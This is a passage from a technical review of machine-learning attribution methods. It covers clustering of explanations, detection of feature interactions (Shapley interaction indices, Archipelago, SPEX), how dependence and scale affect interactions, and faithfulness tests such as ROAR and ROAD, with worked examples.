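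Independent features also favour R-LOCO. If two features are copies of each other, a new model trained without one can use the other, so both get zero even when the original model relies heavily on one of them. Amoukou and Brunel also tried two real datasets with correlated features, where they set high-scoring features to zero and measured the change in error. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO did best, and clustering SHAP values with the same algorithm did no better than plain SHAP. On California house prices, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better for the rest.

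The basic version of R-LOCO fails on a simple function, $f = x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $f = -x_2$ when it is negative, with both features spread evenly around zero. If either feature is removed, the best prediction is always 0, so the squared error grows by $x_2^2$ in both regions. The vectors are therefore the same in both regions, and no algorithm can separate them. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed differences $f - f_{-j}$ to the vector, but that doesn't separate the regions here either. The examples $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$ come from different regions, yet both have an output of −0.5 and the same extended vector, $(0.25, 0.25, -0.5, -0.5)$. The signs would identify the region if $x_2$ were always positive.

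### The same clusters from different causes

If two causal graphs lead to the same data and the same model, they also give the same marginal and conditional Shapley values, LIME scores, heatmaps and R-LOCO scores. A clustering algorithm receives only the attribution vectors, so it produces the same clusters for both graphs, however many examples the analyst adds. This is an inference from how these methods work, not a finding of the studies above.

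For example, a cluster of patients with high attribution scores for a marker of inflammation looks the same whether inflammation caused their disease or the disease caused the inflammation.

A suppressor can define a cluster. In the earlier diabetes test, a patient's breakfast raises her glucose reading but is unrelated to whether she has diabetes. Suppose half the patients skip breakfast and the other half eat 100 grams of carbohydrate. A patient with diabetes typically has a reading of 125 if she skipped breakfast and 165 if she ate. The model takes both the reading and the breakfast as inputs, and it gives each of these patients a 99.8% probability of diabetes, compared with 15% in the population.

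| Patient with diabetes | Score for glucose | Score for breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped breakfast, reading 125 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ate breakfast, reading 165 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

A glucose reading of 165 almost proves diabetes by itself. A reading of 125 is equally typical of a patient without diabetes who has eaten, so it is informative only if we also know whether the patient ate breakfast. The attribution scores correctly describe this difference, but a researcher who clustered them would find two groups of patients with the same diagnosis for different reasons, and might report two subtypes of diabetes when the groups differ only in whether the patients had eaten breakfast.

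### Evidence for a real subgroup

*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes an interactive tool for exploring clusters of explanations and treats the clusters as a source of hypotheses. An analyst can test a hypothesis about the model by editing the inputs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag. A hypothesis about patients needs other evidence, because editing a patient's record can't show whether she has a particular subtype of a disease.

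An analyst can repeat the analysis with another type of model, another attribution method and patients from another hospital, and see whether the same kinds of patient still group together. The Alzheimer's subgroups did not stay separate when Lin and Fukuyama changed the model. An analyst can also simulate patients who vary continuously, without subtypes, and run the same procedure on them. If it produces just as many clusters, the original ones are weak evidence of subtypes. This check would expose the four false age groups that the decision tree produced. The breakfast clusters would pass both checks, because the two groups of patients do differ, though not in their disease.

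Stronger evidence comes from information that neither the model nor the clustering algorithm used, such as how the disease develops over the next five years. Patients who skipped breakfast before one test should do no better or worse than those who ate. If two clusters have different outcomes, the analyst still has to rule out ordinary explanations, such as one group being older.

Showing that the clusters need different treatments requires an experiment. Doctors can randomly assign patients within each cluster to one of two treatments and compare the effects. If one treatment works better in the first cluster and the other in the second, the clusters are useful for choosing a treatment, even if nobody knows the causal graph. The analyst has to fix the clusters before the trial begins, because trying enough ways of dividing the patients afterwards will turn up a difference by chance.

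## Detecting feature interactions

An attribution vector contains one number per feature, so it can't show that two features matter only in combination. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) consider the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with independent, zero-mean features. At the point $(1,1,1)$, every feature has a Shapley value of 1. The additive model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ gives the same three scores, but raising $x_2$ by 1 adds only 1 to its output, compared with 2 for $f$. If $x_3$ were 0, changing $x_2$ would have no effect on $f$.

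Words in a sentence also combine like this. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. The words "never" and "fails" usually make a review more negative, but together they make this one positive. Methods that score single words give both of them positive scores, which hides that each word's effect depends on the other.

A feature's scores across many examples can show that it interacts with another feature. Within a group of similar patients, Günther and colleagues measure how much a feature's SHAP values vary among those who share the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most $\varepsilon$ on average for each of $d$ features, some additive model matches the original within the group with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With 10 features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.01, which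 allows a typical error of 0.1 in a predicted probability. In their heart disease model, the SHAP values for exercise-induced angina ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 among patients who had it. Angina must therefore interact with another feature, but the spread doesn't show which one.

### Effects that do not add up

The basic test for an interaction between two features compares four values:

$$\Delta_{12} = v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing).$$

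Here $v(12)$ is the value when both features are known and $v(\varnothing)$ the value when neither is. The result is the effect of learning the first feature when the second is known, minus its effect when the second is unknown. For $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the example above, it is $2 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 2$. The result can change when other features are also known, so $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is the same difference for features $i$ and $j$ with the features in $S$ already known.

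Functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, applies this idea to a whole function. For independent features, the calculation is as follows.

1. The constant $f_0$ is the average output.
2. The main effect of a feature is the average output given its value, minus the constant: $f_1(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_1] - f_0$.
3. The interaction term of a pair is the average output given both values, minus the constant and the two main effects.
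4. Larger sets follow the same pattern until the terms add up to $f$.

*A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) notes that this decomposition is unique when the features are independent. The variances of the terms then sum to the variance of the output, so an analyst can calculate the share due to interactions. Suppose the output is 1 if two fair coins both show heads, and 0 otherwise. The average is ¼. Each coin's main effect is +¼ for heads and −¼ for tails, and the interaction term is +¼ if the coins match and −¼ if they differ. All three terms have the same variance, so the interaction accounts for a third of the output's variance.

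Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced a related measure, the H-statistic, in 2008. It extends partial dependence from one feature to two, and compares the result for the pair with the results for each feature alone:

$$H^2_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \bigl[PD_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - PD_j(x_{ij}) - PD_k(x_{ik})\bigr]^2}{\sum_i PD_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2},$$

where $i$ runs over the examples and each $PD$ has its mean subtracted. For the two coins, $H^2$ is again ⅓. A direct calculation on 1,000 examples requires a million model runs per pair, so analysts usually work with a sample.

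Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that opposite kinds of logic can produce the same interaction value, so a user may not be able to tell from even an exact value which kind the model uses. For example, one model might output 1 if at least one of two fair coins shows heads, and another only if both do.

| Known | At least one head, both coins show heads | Two heads required, only the first coin shows heads |
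|---|---|---|
| Neither coin | ¾ | ¼ |
| First coin | 1 | ½ |
| Second coin | 1 | 0 |
| Both coins | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −¼ | −¼ |

In both cases, the first coin makes no difference once the second is known. When one head is enough, the second coin already guarantees the output, so the first is redundant. When two heads are required, the second coin has ruled out a positive output, so the first has no effect. Oh calls this a "gated" feature.

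Oh's method distinguishes the cases by also measuring what the other features do without the feature being explained. If they reproduce at least half of its lost effect, the method labels the feature redundant. Here the second coin raises the expected output by ¼ in the first case and lowers it by ¼ in the second. In tests on known functions, the method identified redundant and gated features with about 75% accuracy, while interaction values alone could not separate them. On eight real datasets, it gave different labels to between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values. The method is slightly worse than existing measures at finding interacting pairs in trained models. The same labels work about equally well when an analyst derives them from Shapley interaction values.

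### Dividing a joint effect

With more than two features, a detector has to combine the differences $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ from many sets $S$. The Shapley interaction index averages them with weights like those of the Shapley value:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

These averages do not satisfy completeness. The Shapley values of the single features and the indices for every pair usually do not add up to the output minus the baseline. Three later methods correct this in different ways. The descriptions below cover the versions limited to pairs.

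- $n$-Shapley values, also called k-SII, keep the index for each pair and subtract half of it from each of the two features' Shapley values.
- The Shapley–Taylor index gives a single feature only what it adds when nothing else is known, then divides everything else among the pairs.
- Faith-Shap fits a regression that approximates $v$ as a sum of terms for single features and pairs. It uses the same weights as KernelSHAP and matches $v$ exactly when no features or all features are known.

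Suppose a program approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant meets four criteria, and the baseline applicant meets none. The methods divide the credit for an approval as follows.

| Method | Each criterion | Each of the six pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ¼ | – | 1 |
| Shapley values with the interaction index | ¼ | ⅓ | 3 |
| $n$-Shapley values | −¼ | ⅓ | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | ⅙ | 1 |
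| Faith-Shap | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

The program contains a single interaction among all four criteria, which no table of features and pairs can represent. The negative scores compensate for the scores of the pairs, which total 2 under $n$-Shapley values. They don't mean that meeting a criterion hurts the applicant. If the analyst allows interactions among up to four features, all three methods that satisfy completeness give a score of 1 to the full set and 0 to everything else. The numbers for pairs are therefore easy to misread unless the analyst has reason to believe the model has no larger interactions.

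Larger sets require more computation. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^n$ sets of known features, about a million for 20 features. Faster exact algorithms exist for decision trees. *PolySHAP* (2026) extends the Faith-Shap regression to any list of interactions the analyst chooses, and recovers ordinary Shapley values from the result.

Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice instead of using sets of features. It computes the score of one feature, then attributes that score to all the features. The result for two features is the contribution of one to the contribution of the other. For $f = x_1x_2$ and a baseline of $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of $x_1x_2/2$. Applying it again to $x_1x_2/2$ gives each feature $x_1x_2/4$. At $(1,1)$, the interaction score is therefore ¼ in each direction, and each feature also has a score of ¼ with itself.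 But changing either feature alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0, so $\Delta_{12}$ assigns the whole output of 1 to the interaction. The method also needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in networks with ReLU units, so users have to substitute smoother units.

### Finding groups of features

Other detectors look for sets of interacting features without computing a value for every combination. Neural Interaction Detection, from 2018, finds them using a network's weights. Features can interact only if they feed into the same hidden unit, directly or through later layers. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the method scores a set of features by multiplying the smallest of their absolute weights into that unit by a measure of how strongly the unit can influence the output. This takes no extra model runs, but large weights don't prove an interaction, because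 a ReLU unit that is active for every real example only adds up its weighted inputs.

Archipelago, from 2020, runs the model instead. It computes the difference $\Delta_{ij}$ for every pair, first with all other features at their actual values and then with all others at the baseline. It merges overlapping pairs into larger sets and scores each set by

$$f(x_I, x'_{\bar I}) - f(x'),$$

the change in output when the features in the set $I$ take their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline $x'$. For the loan program, every pair of criteria interacts when the other two are met, so Archipelago merges all four and gives the set a score of 1. It needs roughly $n^2$ model runs, or about 10,000 for 100 features.

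Sivill and Flach's Shapley Sets also scores whole groups, but finds them with a number of tests that grows only as $n \log n$. It checks whether a feature interacts with all the remaining features taken together:

$$\bigl|v(\{i\} \cup S) - v(S) - v(\{i\})\bigr| > \epsilon,$$

where $v$ is measured from the baseline. If it does, the algorithm splits $S$ in half and repeats the test on each half until it reaches single features. For $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, it gives a score of 1 to the first feature and 2 to the other two together.

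Halving can miss interactions that need many features at once. In the loan program, when the baseline applicant meets no criteria, the first criterion interacts with the other three together, but not with any one or two of them. Sivill and Flach draw both the inputs and the baselines at random from the data, so other draws may reveal the interaction. Merging can group features that don't interact with each other. If age interacts with salt and salt with sleep, Archipelago and Shapley Sets put all three in one group, even if age and sleep don't interact.

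### A test with known grammars

Researchers seldom know which interactions a trained network has learned. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) addressed this problem in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* by training small networks on artificial languages. In one language, a string was valid if its first two symbols were identical. In another, it had to consist of correctly nested round and square brackets. The networks classified every training and test string correctly, so they very probably relied on these rules.

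A good detector should then give its highest scores to the first two symbols, or to matching brackets. The table shows how highly each method ranked the correct interactions, where 1 means always first and about 0.5 is chance. "Group ablation" is the change in output when both features are removed.

| Method | Identical symbols, zero baseline | Identical symbols, valid strings as baseline | Identical symbols, invalid strings as baseline | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, other bracket type as baseline |
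|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The baseline mattered as much as the method. Both Shapley indices scored perfectly with a suitable baseline but close to chance on brackets with a baseline of zeros. They also scored 0.99 on brackets under the conditional rule. Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each found the identical symbols perfectly with one of the baselines, although Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that both methods "consistently fail". Group ablation did well even though it never subtracts the separate effects of the two features, so a high rank in this test doesn't prove that a method isolates interactions.

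The best baseline depended on the task. Jumelet and Zuidema also examined the language model RoBERTa after training it to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. They compared the strongest interactions with the grammatical links that a parser found between words. The zero baseline gave some of the best results, with a score of 0.75 for the Shapley interaction index. Nobody knows how closely RoBERTa follows those links, so a low score could mean either that the detector missed interactions or that it correctly showed that the model doesn't follow the links closely.

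### Interactions among hundreds of words

To compute the Shapley indices exactly, Jumelet and Zuidema had to limit the English sentences to 14 words. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, can handle about 1,000 words by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It replaces words with a mask symbol, runs the model on many masked versions, and analyses the outputs with a Fourier transform, which gives every set of words $T$ a coefficient:

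$$c_T = \frac{\sum_K \pm f(K)}{2^n}.$$

Here $f(K)$ is the output when only the words in $K$ remain, and the sum runs over every $K$. The sign is plus if $K$ contains an even number of the words in $T$ and minus if odd. For a pair of words, $c_T$ is a quarter of the average of $\Delta_{ij}$ over all sets of other words. Computing every coefficient would again take $2^n$ runs, so SPEX finds the large ones as follows.

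1. It chooses masks in a pattern that adds the coefficients together in groups. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
2. It shifts the pattern of masks several times. Each shift keeps or reverses the sign of a coefficient, depending on which words belong to it.
3. It treats these signs as a coded message and decodes them with an error-correcting code, the kind of code that recovers data from a noisy channel. This identifies the words.
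4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the decoding to find more.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five words in a 100-word input, which contains about 75 million sets of five words. Kang and colleagues found that the recovered interactions predicted the model's output on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score single words. For a question whose answer required three sentences out of 128, the strongest three-way interaction was between those three sentences.

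In another example, GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, gave the wrong answer 92% of the time to a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. A developer could test this by describing the same situation without those words.

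In *ProxySPEX* (2025), Butler, Agarwal and colleagues reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They observed that when several words interact strongly, smaller sets of the same words usually do too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one feature from a top interaction were also among the strongest interactions. ProxySPEX therefore trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the language model's output from the mask, then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the whole ensemble. On four datasets, the explanations predicted the outputs of masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear regression on single features.

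Both methods can fail when their assumptions don't hold. SPEX needs the interactions to be sparse, and ProxySPEX works best when smaller sets of the interacting features also have an effect, which isn't true of an exclusive-or between two words. The tests used fairly small models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show that interactions are equally sparse in today's much larger models. Masked sentences also differ from the text the model was trained on, so some of the interactions may only describe how the model handles damaged text.

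### Features that always occur together

All these measures start from a value function, and when features are dependent, the choice of value function can determine whether there is an interaction. In the earlier example, the two features are always equal, with half the data at $(0,0)$ and half at $(1,1)$. The additive model $f = x_1 + x_2$ has an average output of 1 and an output of 2 at $(1,1)$.

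Under the conditional rule, learning either feature reveals the other, so $v(1) = v(2) = 2$ and the interaction is $2 - 2 - 2 + 1 = -1$. Under the marginal rule, learning one feature leaves the other at its average of ½, so $v(1) = v(2) = 1.5$ and the interaction is $2 - 1.5 - 1.5 + 1 = 0$. The zero correctly reflects that this model only adds its inputs. The −1 measures redundancy, since the second feature reveals nothing new once the first is known.

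The marginal rule also has a problem, because its result can depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. The models $f = x_1x_2$ and $f = x_1$ differ only at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which are absent from the data. Both have an average output of ½ and an output of 1 at $(1,1)$. For the product, $v(1) = v(2) = 0.5$, so the marginal interaction is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5$. For $f = x_1$, $v(1) = 1$ and $v(2) = 0.5$, so it is $1 - 1 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0$.

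| Model | Conditional interaction | Marginal interaction |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | −1 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | −0.5 | 0 |

A developer can rely on the marginal result to learn how the program handles any possible input, but a scientist can't use it to learn whether the features interact in the data, because both models fit the data equally well.

Shapley Sets produces different groups for the same reason. Sivill and Flach consider $f = x_1 + x_3$, where $x_2$ always equals $x_3$. Under the conditional rule, their method groups $x_2$ with $x_3$, though the model ignores $x_2$. They regard this as an advantage because the method avoids dividing credit between the two features and needs no causal graph. A joint score is a fair way to report that the data can't separate the two features, but it would be a mistake to infer from the group that the model combines them.

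When features are dependent, the variances of the functional ANOVA's terms no longer add up to the variance of the output, so analysts often use each term's covariance with the output instead. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), this covariance can be negative for an interaction, even though allowing an additional interaction can never worsen the best possible fit. An analyst therefore can't decide which interactions to include by choosing those with the largest covariances.

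Correlated features don't always cause false alarms. *SAILS* (2026) describes a detector based on how a feature's effect changes among nearby examples, so it relies less on impossible combinations of feature values. In simulations, it correctly detected no interaction between the feature of interest and an irrelevant feature strongly correlated with it. False alarms became slightly more common when the true function contained interactions among more than two features. The detector still needs features to vary separately among nearby examples, so if two features are always equal, it can't show what happens when only one changes.

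### Separating interactions from dependencies

Interaction and dependence can also cancel each other. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, study how much of the target's variance the features explain. Let $v(S)$ be the variance that the best model can explain using only the features in $S$. The difference

$$\Psi = v(12) - v(1) - v(2)$$

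shows whether the two features explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone.

Suppose the target is $X_1 + X_2$ and the features are independent with equal variances. Each feature alone explains half the variance, and together they explain all of it, so $\Psi$ is 0. Now suppose the target is $X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt6\,X_1X_2$ and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. Each feature alone still explains half the variance, and together they still explain all of it, so the values of $v$, as shares of the total variance, are the same as before despite the strong interaction. No method that uses only these shares can distinguish the two cases.

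König and colleagues separate them by fitting one additional model. They write the best prediction as

$$f^*(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + h(x),$$

where $g_1 + g_2$ is the best additive model and $h$ is whatever it can't explain. They call $h$ the pure interaction. They then prove that

$$\Psi = \mathrm{Var}(h) - \bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_1 \mid X_2]) + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_2 \mid X_1]) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2)\bigr].$$

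The term $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is the contribution of interactions, and the bracket is the contribution of dependencies. In the product example, each equals 26% of the target's variance, so they cancel.

The bracket can be positive or negative. In one of their examples, students who do their homework score higher in an exam, and so do students who study for at least ten hours. Students who do one usually do the other, so each feature partly replaces the other and $\Psi$ is negative. In another, students who do their homework tend to skip a review session that would also have raised their scores. Attendance alone then does not predict the score, because the benefit of the session cancels the disadvantage of having done less homework. The two features explain more together than they do separately, so $\Psi$ is positive even though their effects on the score are additive.

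The same thing happens in real data. König and colleagues analysed 6,496 wines and measured how much accuracy a model loses without each feature. Residual sugar and density had the highest scores, mainly because they depend on each other. Sugar makes wine denser, and the two features have opposite relations to quality that cancel unless the model has both. Citric acidity scored near zero even though it was one of the best predictors by itself, because other features contain similar information. In data on Californian house prices, longitude and latitude had high scores mostly because they interact, since a location requires both.

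The pure interaction belongs to the data as well as the function. For a term $cX_1X_2$, where both features are normal with variance 1 and correlation $\beta$, the derivation by König and colleagues simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = c^2\,\frac{(1-\beta^2)^2}{1+\beta^2}.$$

This is $c^2$ for independent features, $0.45\,c^2$ at a correlation of 0.5, and close to zero when the features are almost identical, because $X_1X_2$ then behaves like $X_1^2$, which an additive model can learn. A hospital whose patients' features are more closely correlated could therefore measure a weaker interaction, even if the biology were the same.

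If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the pure interaction of $x_1x_2$ is zero. The additive part is not unique either, because $x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ all give the same predictions. König and colleagues' proof of uniqueness for discrete features doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every combination of values occurs.

### How the scale changes an interaction

An interaction can also appear or disappear when an analyst expresses the same predictions on another scale. Suppose a model predicts a stroke risk of 1% for people with neither of two risk factors, 2% with only the first, 3% with only the second and 6% with both.

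| Scale | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% | 2 percentage points |
| Logarithm of the risk | −4.61 | −3.91 | −3.51 | −2.81 | 0 |
| Log odds | −4.60 | −3.89 | −3.48 | −2.75 | 0.02 |

The first factor doubles the risk and the second triples it, so together they multiply it by six. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the interaction disappears on the logarithmic scale. If the risk with both factors were 4%, the effects would add up on the probability scale but not on the logarithmic one. In general, if the factors separately multiply a risk of $p$ by $r_1$ and $r_2$, the additive and multiplicative predictions for people with both differ by $p(r_1 - 1)(r_2 - 1)$. This difference is nonzero whenever both factors have an effect, so there must then be an interaction on at least one of the scales.

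*Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) finds the same problem in models that predict when an event will happen. Many of these models sum effects on the scale of the log hazard, where the hazard is the rate at which the event occurs among people who haven't had it yet. Converting the output to the hazard or to a survival probability can create interactions that were absent on the log scale. It can also make a constant effect appear to change over time.

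A report of an interaction should therefore use a scale that suits its purpose, and name it. If removing the first factor returns people to the risk of those who never had it, treatment prevents three strokes per 100 people who also have the second factor, but only one per 100 people who don't. A doctor with few places in a treatment programme needs the probability scale, which shows this difference. If a factor raises the risk for one group and lowers it for another, the interaction persists on every scale that preserves the order of the predictions.

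### Interactions between causes in the world

A developer can confirm that two features interact in a model by changing both inputs and running the model, but this doesn't show that the real features interact as causes. Suppose that eating less salt prevents two strokes per 100 old people and none among the young, and that salt intake is unrelated to age. As in the earlier example, 90% of people with reading glasses are old, but only 10% of those without. If the data don't record age, an accurate model predicts that eating less salt lowers the risk of stroke by 1.8 percentage points for people with glasses and 0.2 for people without them. Salt and glasses interact strongly in the model, but giving people glasses would not change the effect of salt.

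Causes can also interact even when the model contains no interaction between them. Suppose salt raises blood pressure, and therefore the risk of a stroke, only in people who take a certain drug. A model that predicts strokes from blood pressure alone contains no interaction between salt and the drug. The marginal rule therefore shows none, and the conditional rule can't distinguish a causal effect on blood pressure from a correlation with it.

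A factorial experiment can establish whether two causes interact. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups, which get the low-salt diet, the drug, both or neither. They then compare the average outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(1,1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(1,0)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(0,1)] + \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(0,0)].$$

This is $\Delta_{12}$ with real interventions in place of known inputs. Random assignment removes confounding and ensures that all four combinations occur, including any that are rare in ordinary records. The researchers should choose the scale in advance, since the same four averages can show an interaction on one scale and none on another. With four equal groups, they also need about four times as many participants to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size.

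Researchers sometimes randomise only one factor and compare its effect across existing groups. If they assigned the low-salt diet at random and compared people with and without reading glasses, they would find the model's effects of 1.8 and 0.2 percentage points. The diet really would help one group more than the other, and a doctor could use that difference to decide whom to treat. To find out whether the glasses cause the difference, researchers would have to assign them at random too.

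## Evaluating attributions without a known right answer

Experiments can show whether two causes interact, but they cannot reveal the correct attribution scores for a trained network. Researchers therefore judge attribution methods indirectly, most often with faithfulness tests. In these tests, they remove or alter the features that a method scored as important and measure how the model's output changes.

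A deletion test removes features from highest score to lowest and runs the model after each step. Removing a pixel from a photograph means replacing it with a fixed value, such as the average colour. The output should fall quickly if the model relies on the high-scoring features. An insertion test starts with a blank input and adds the highest-scoring features first, so the output should rise quickly.

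For example, take the model $3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, the input $(1,1,1)$ and a replacement value of 0. Removing the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives outputs of 6, 3, 1 and 0, which average 2.5. The reverse order gives 6, 5, 3 and 0, which average 3.5. The first ranking does better on the deletion test because its average is lower.

The choice of replacement value can decide which method scores best. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out that if the features are altered in a suitable way, such a test reproduces SHAP or LIME exactly and gives that method a perfect score. The earlier comparison on LendingClub loans favoured marginal Shapley values in this way.

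### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion also produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on, and this alone may cause the output to fall. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the altered photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

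Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this comparison. It scores every pixel in the training and test images, replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains new networks from scratch on the result. If the attribution method is good, the new networks should be inaccurate. The table shows their accuracy after 90% of pixels were replaced, averaged over five networks.

| How pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
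|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| At random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared computes gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image and averages their squares, while VarGrad takes the variance of such a set of gradients.

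Three popular methods did worse than random guessing, partly because the test ranked pixels with strongly negative scores as the least important. The pixels it kept therefore included those with the most negative slopes. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, all three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring alone does not come close to explaining why the two noisy methods did so well.

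As with R-LOCO, a feature the original network relied on can seem unimportant because the new network uses a copy of it instead. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking for a sudden drop once all the copies are gone.

### Clues in the shape of the removed area

Suppose a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR paints over it. The network retrained on the altered pictures can then infer the answer from the position of the painted patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

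Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give this example and describe the problem with mutual information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third cancels part of the second if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image, but it is zero when every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour.

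To test how much the mask reveals, researchers trained networks on masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks that saw the full images.

The ROAD (remove and debias) test makes it harder to tell which pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, then adds a little noise. When several adjacent pixels are missing, their values depend on each other, so ROAD solves the equations for all of them together.

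Rong and colleagues then compared how different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods. The correlation between the rankings from removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first was −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling. With the new filling, retraining also made little difference to the ranking, so ROAD leaves it out, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The agreement shows that the ranking depends less on the details of the procedure, but two versions of a test that agree can still share a bias.

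Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias. They blurred attribution maps without using the model or the image, which, by a basic theorem of information theory, can't add information about the model. Yet Gaussian blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD. Another smoothing method did almost as well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect, where smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of the best methods.

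This is probably because a network can guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours but can't guess the contents of a large hole. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a bird dataset and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed random pixels and 28% when they removed one randomly placed rectangle, though neither choice used any information about the model. The same effect may also help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since they tended to remove whole objects.

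ROAR can penalise a correct attribution. Suppose the target is the result of one fair coin, and a poor model outputs the result of another, unrelated coin. A correct attribution ranks the second coin highest. ROAR removes that coin, trains a new model on the first coin and gets perfect accuracy, so the attribution appears to have failed.

### Removing a suppressor

Haufe and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests, including ROAR and ROAD, favour methods that give credit to suppressors, the features that only cancel noise in another feature. In the earlier example, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $X_2$ is standard normal and independent of $Y$. The two features sum to $Y$, so the best model always predicts $Y$ correctly.

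With $X_1$ alone, the best guess for $Y$ is the sign of $X_1$. When $Y = 1$, this guess is wrong only if $X_2$ is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The other case is symmetrical, so the accuracy is 84%. With $X_2$ alone, the accuracy is 50%. The table compares three ways of removing a feature.

| Feature removed | Train a new model | Keep the model, insert the average | Keep the model, shuffle the feature |
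|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $X_2$ | 84% | 84% | 76% |

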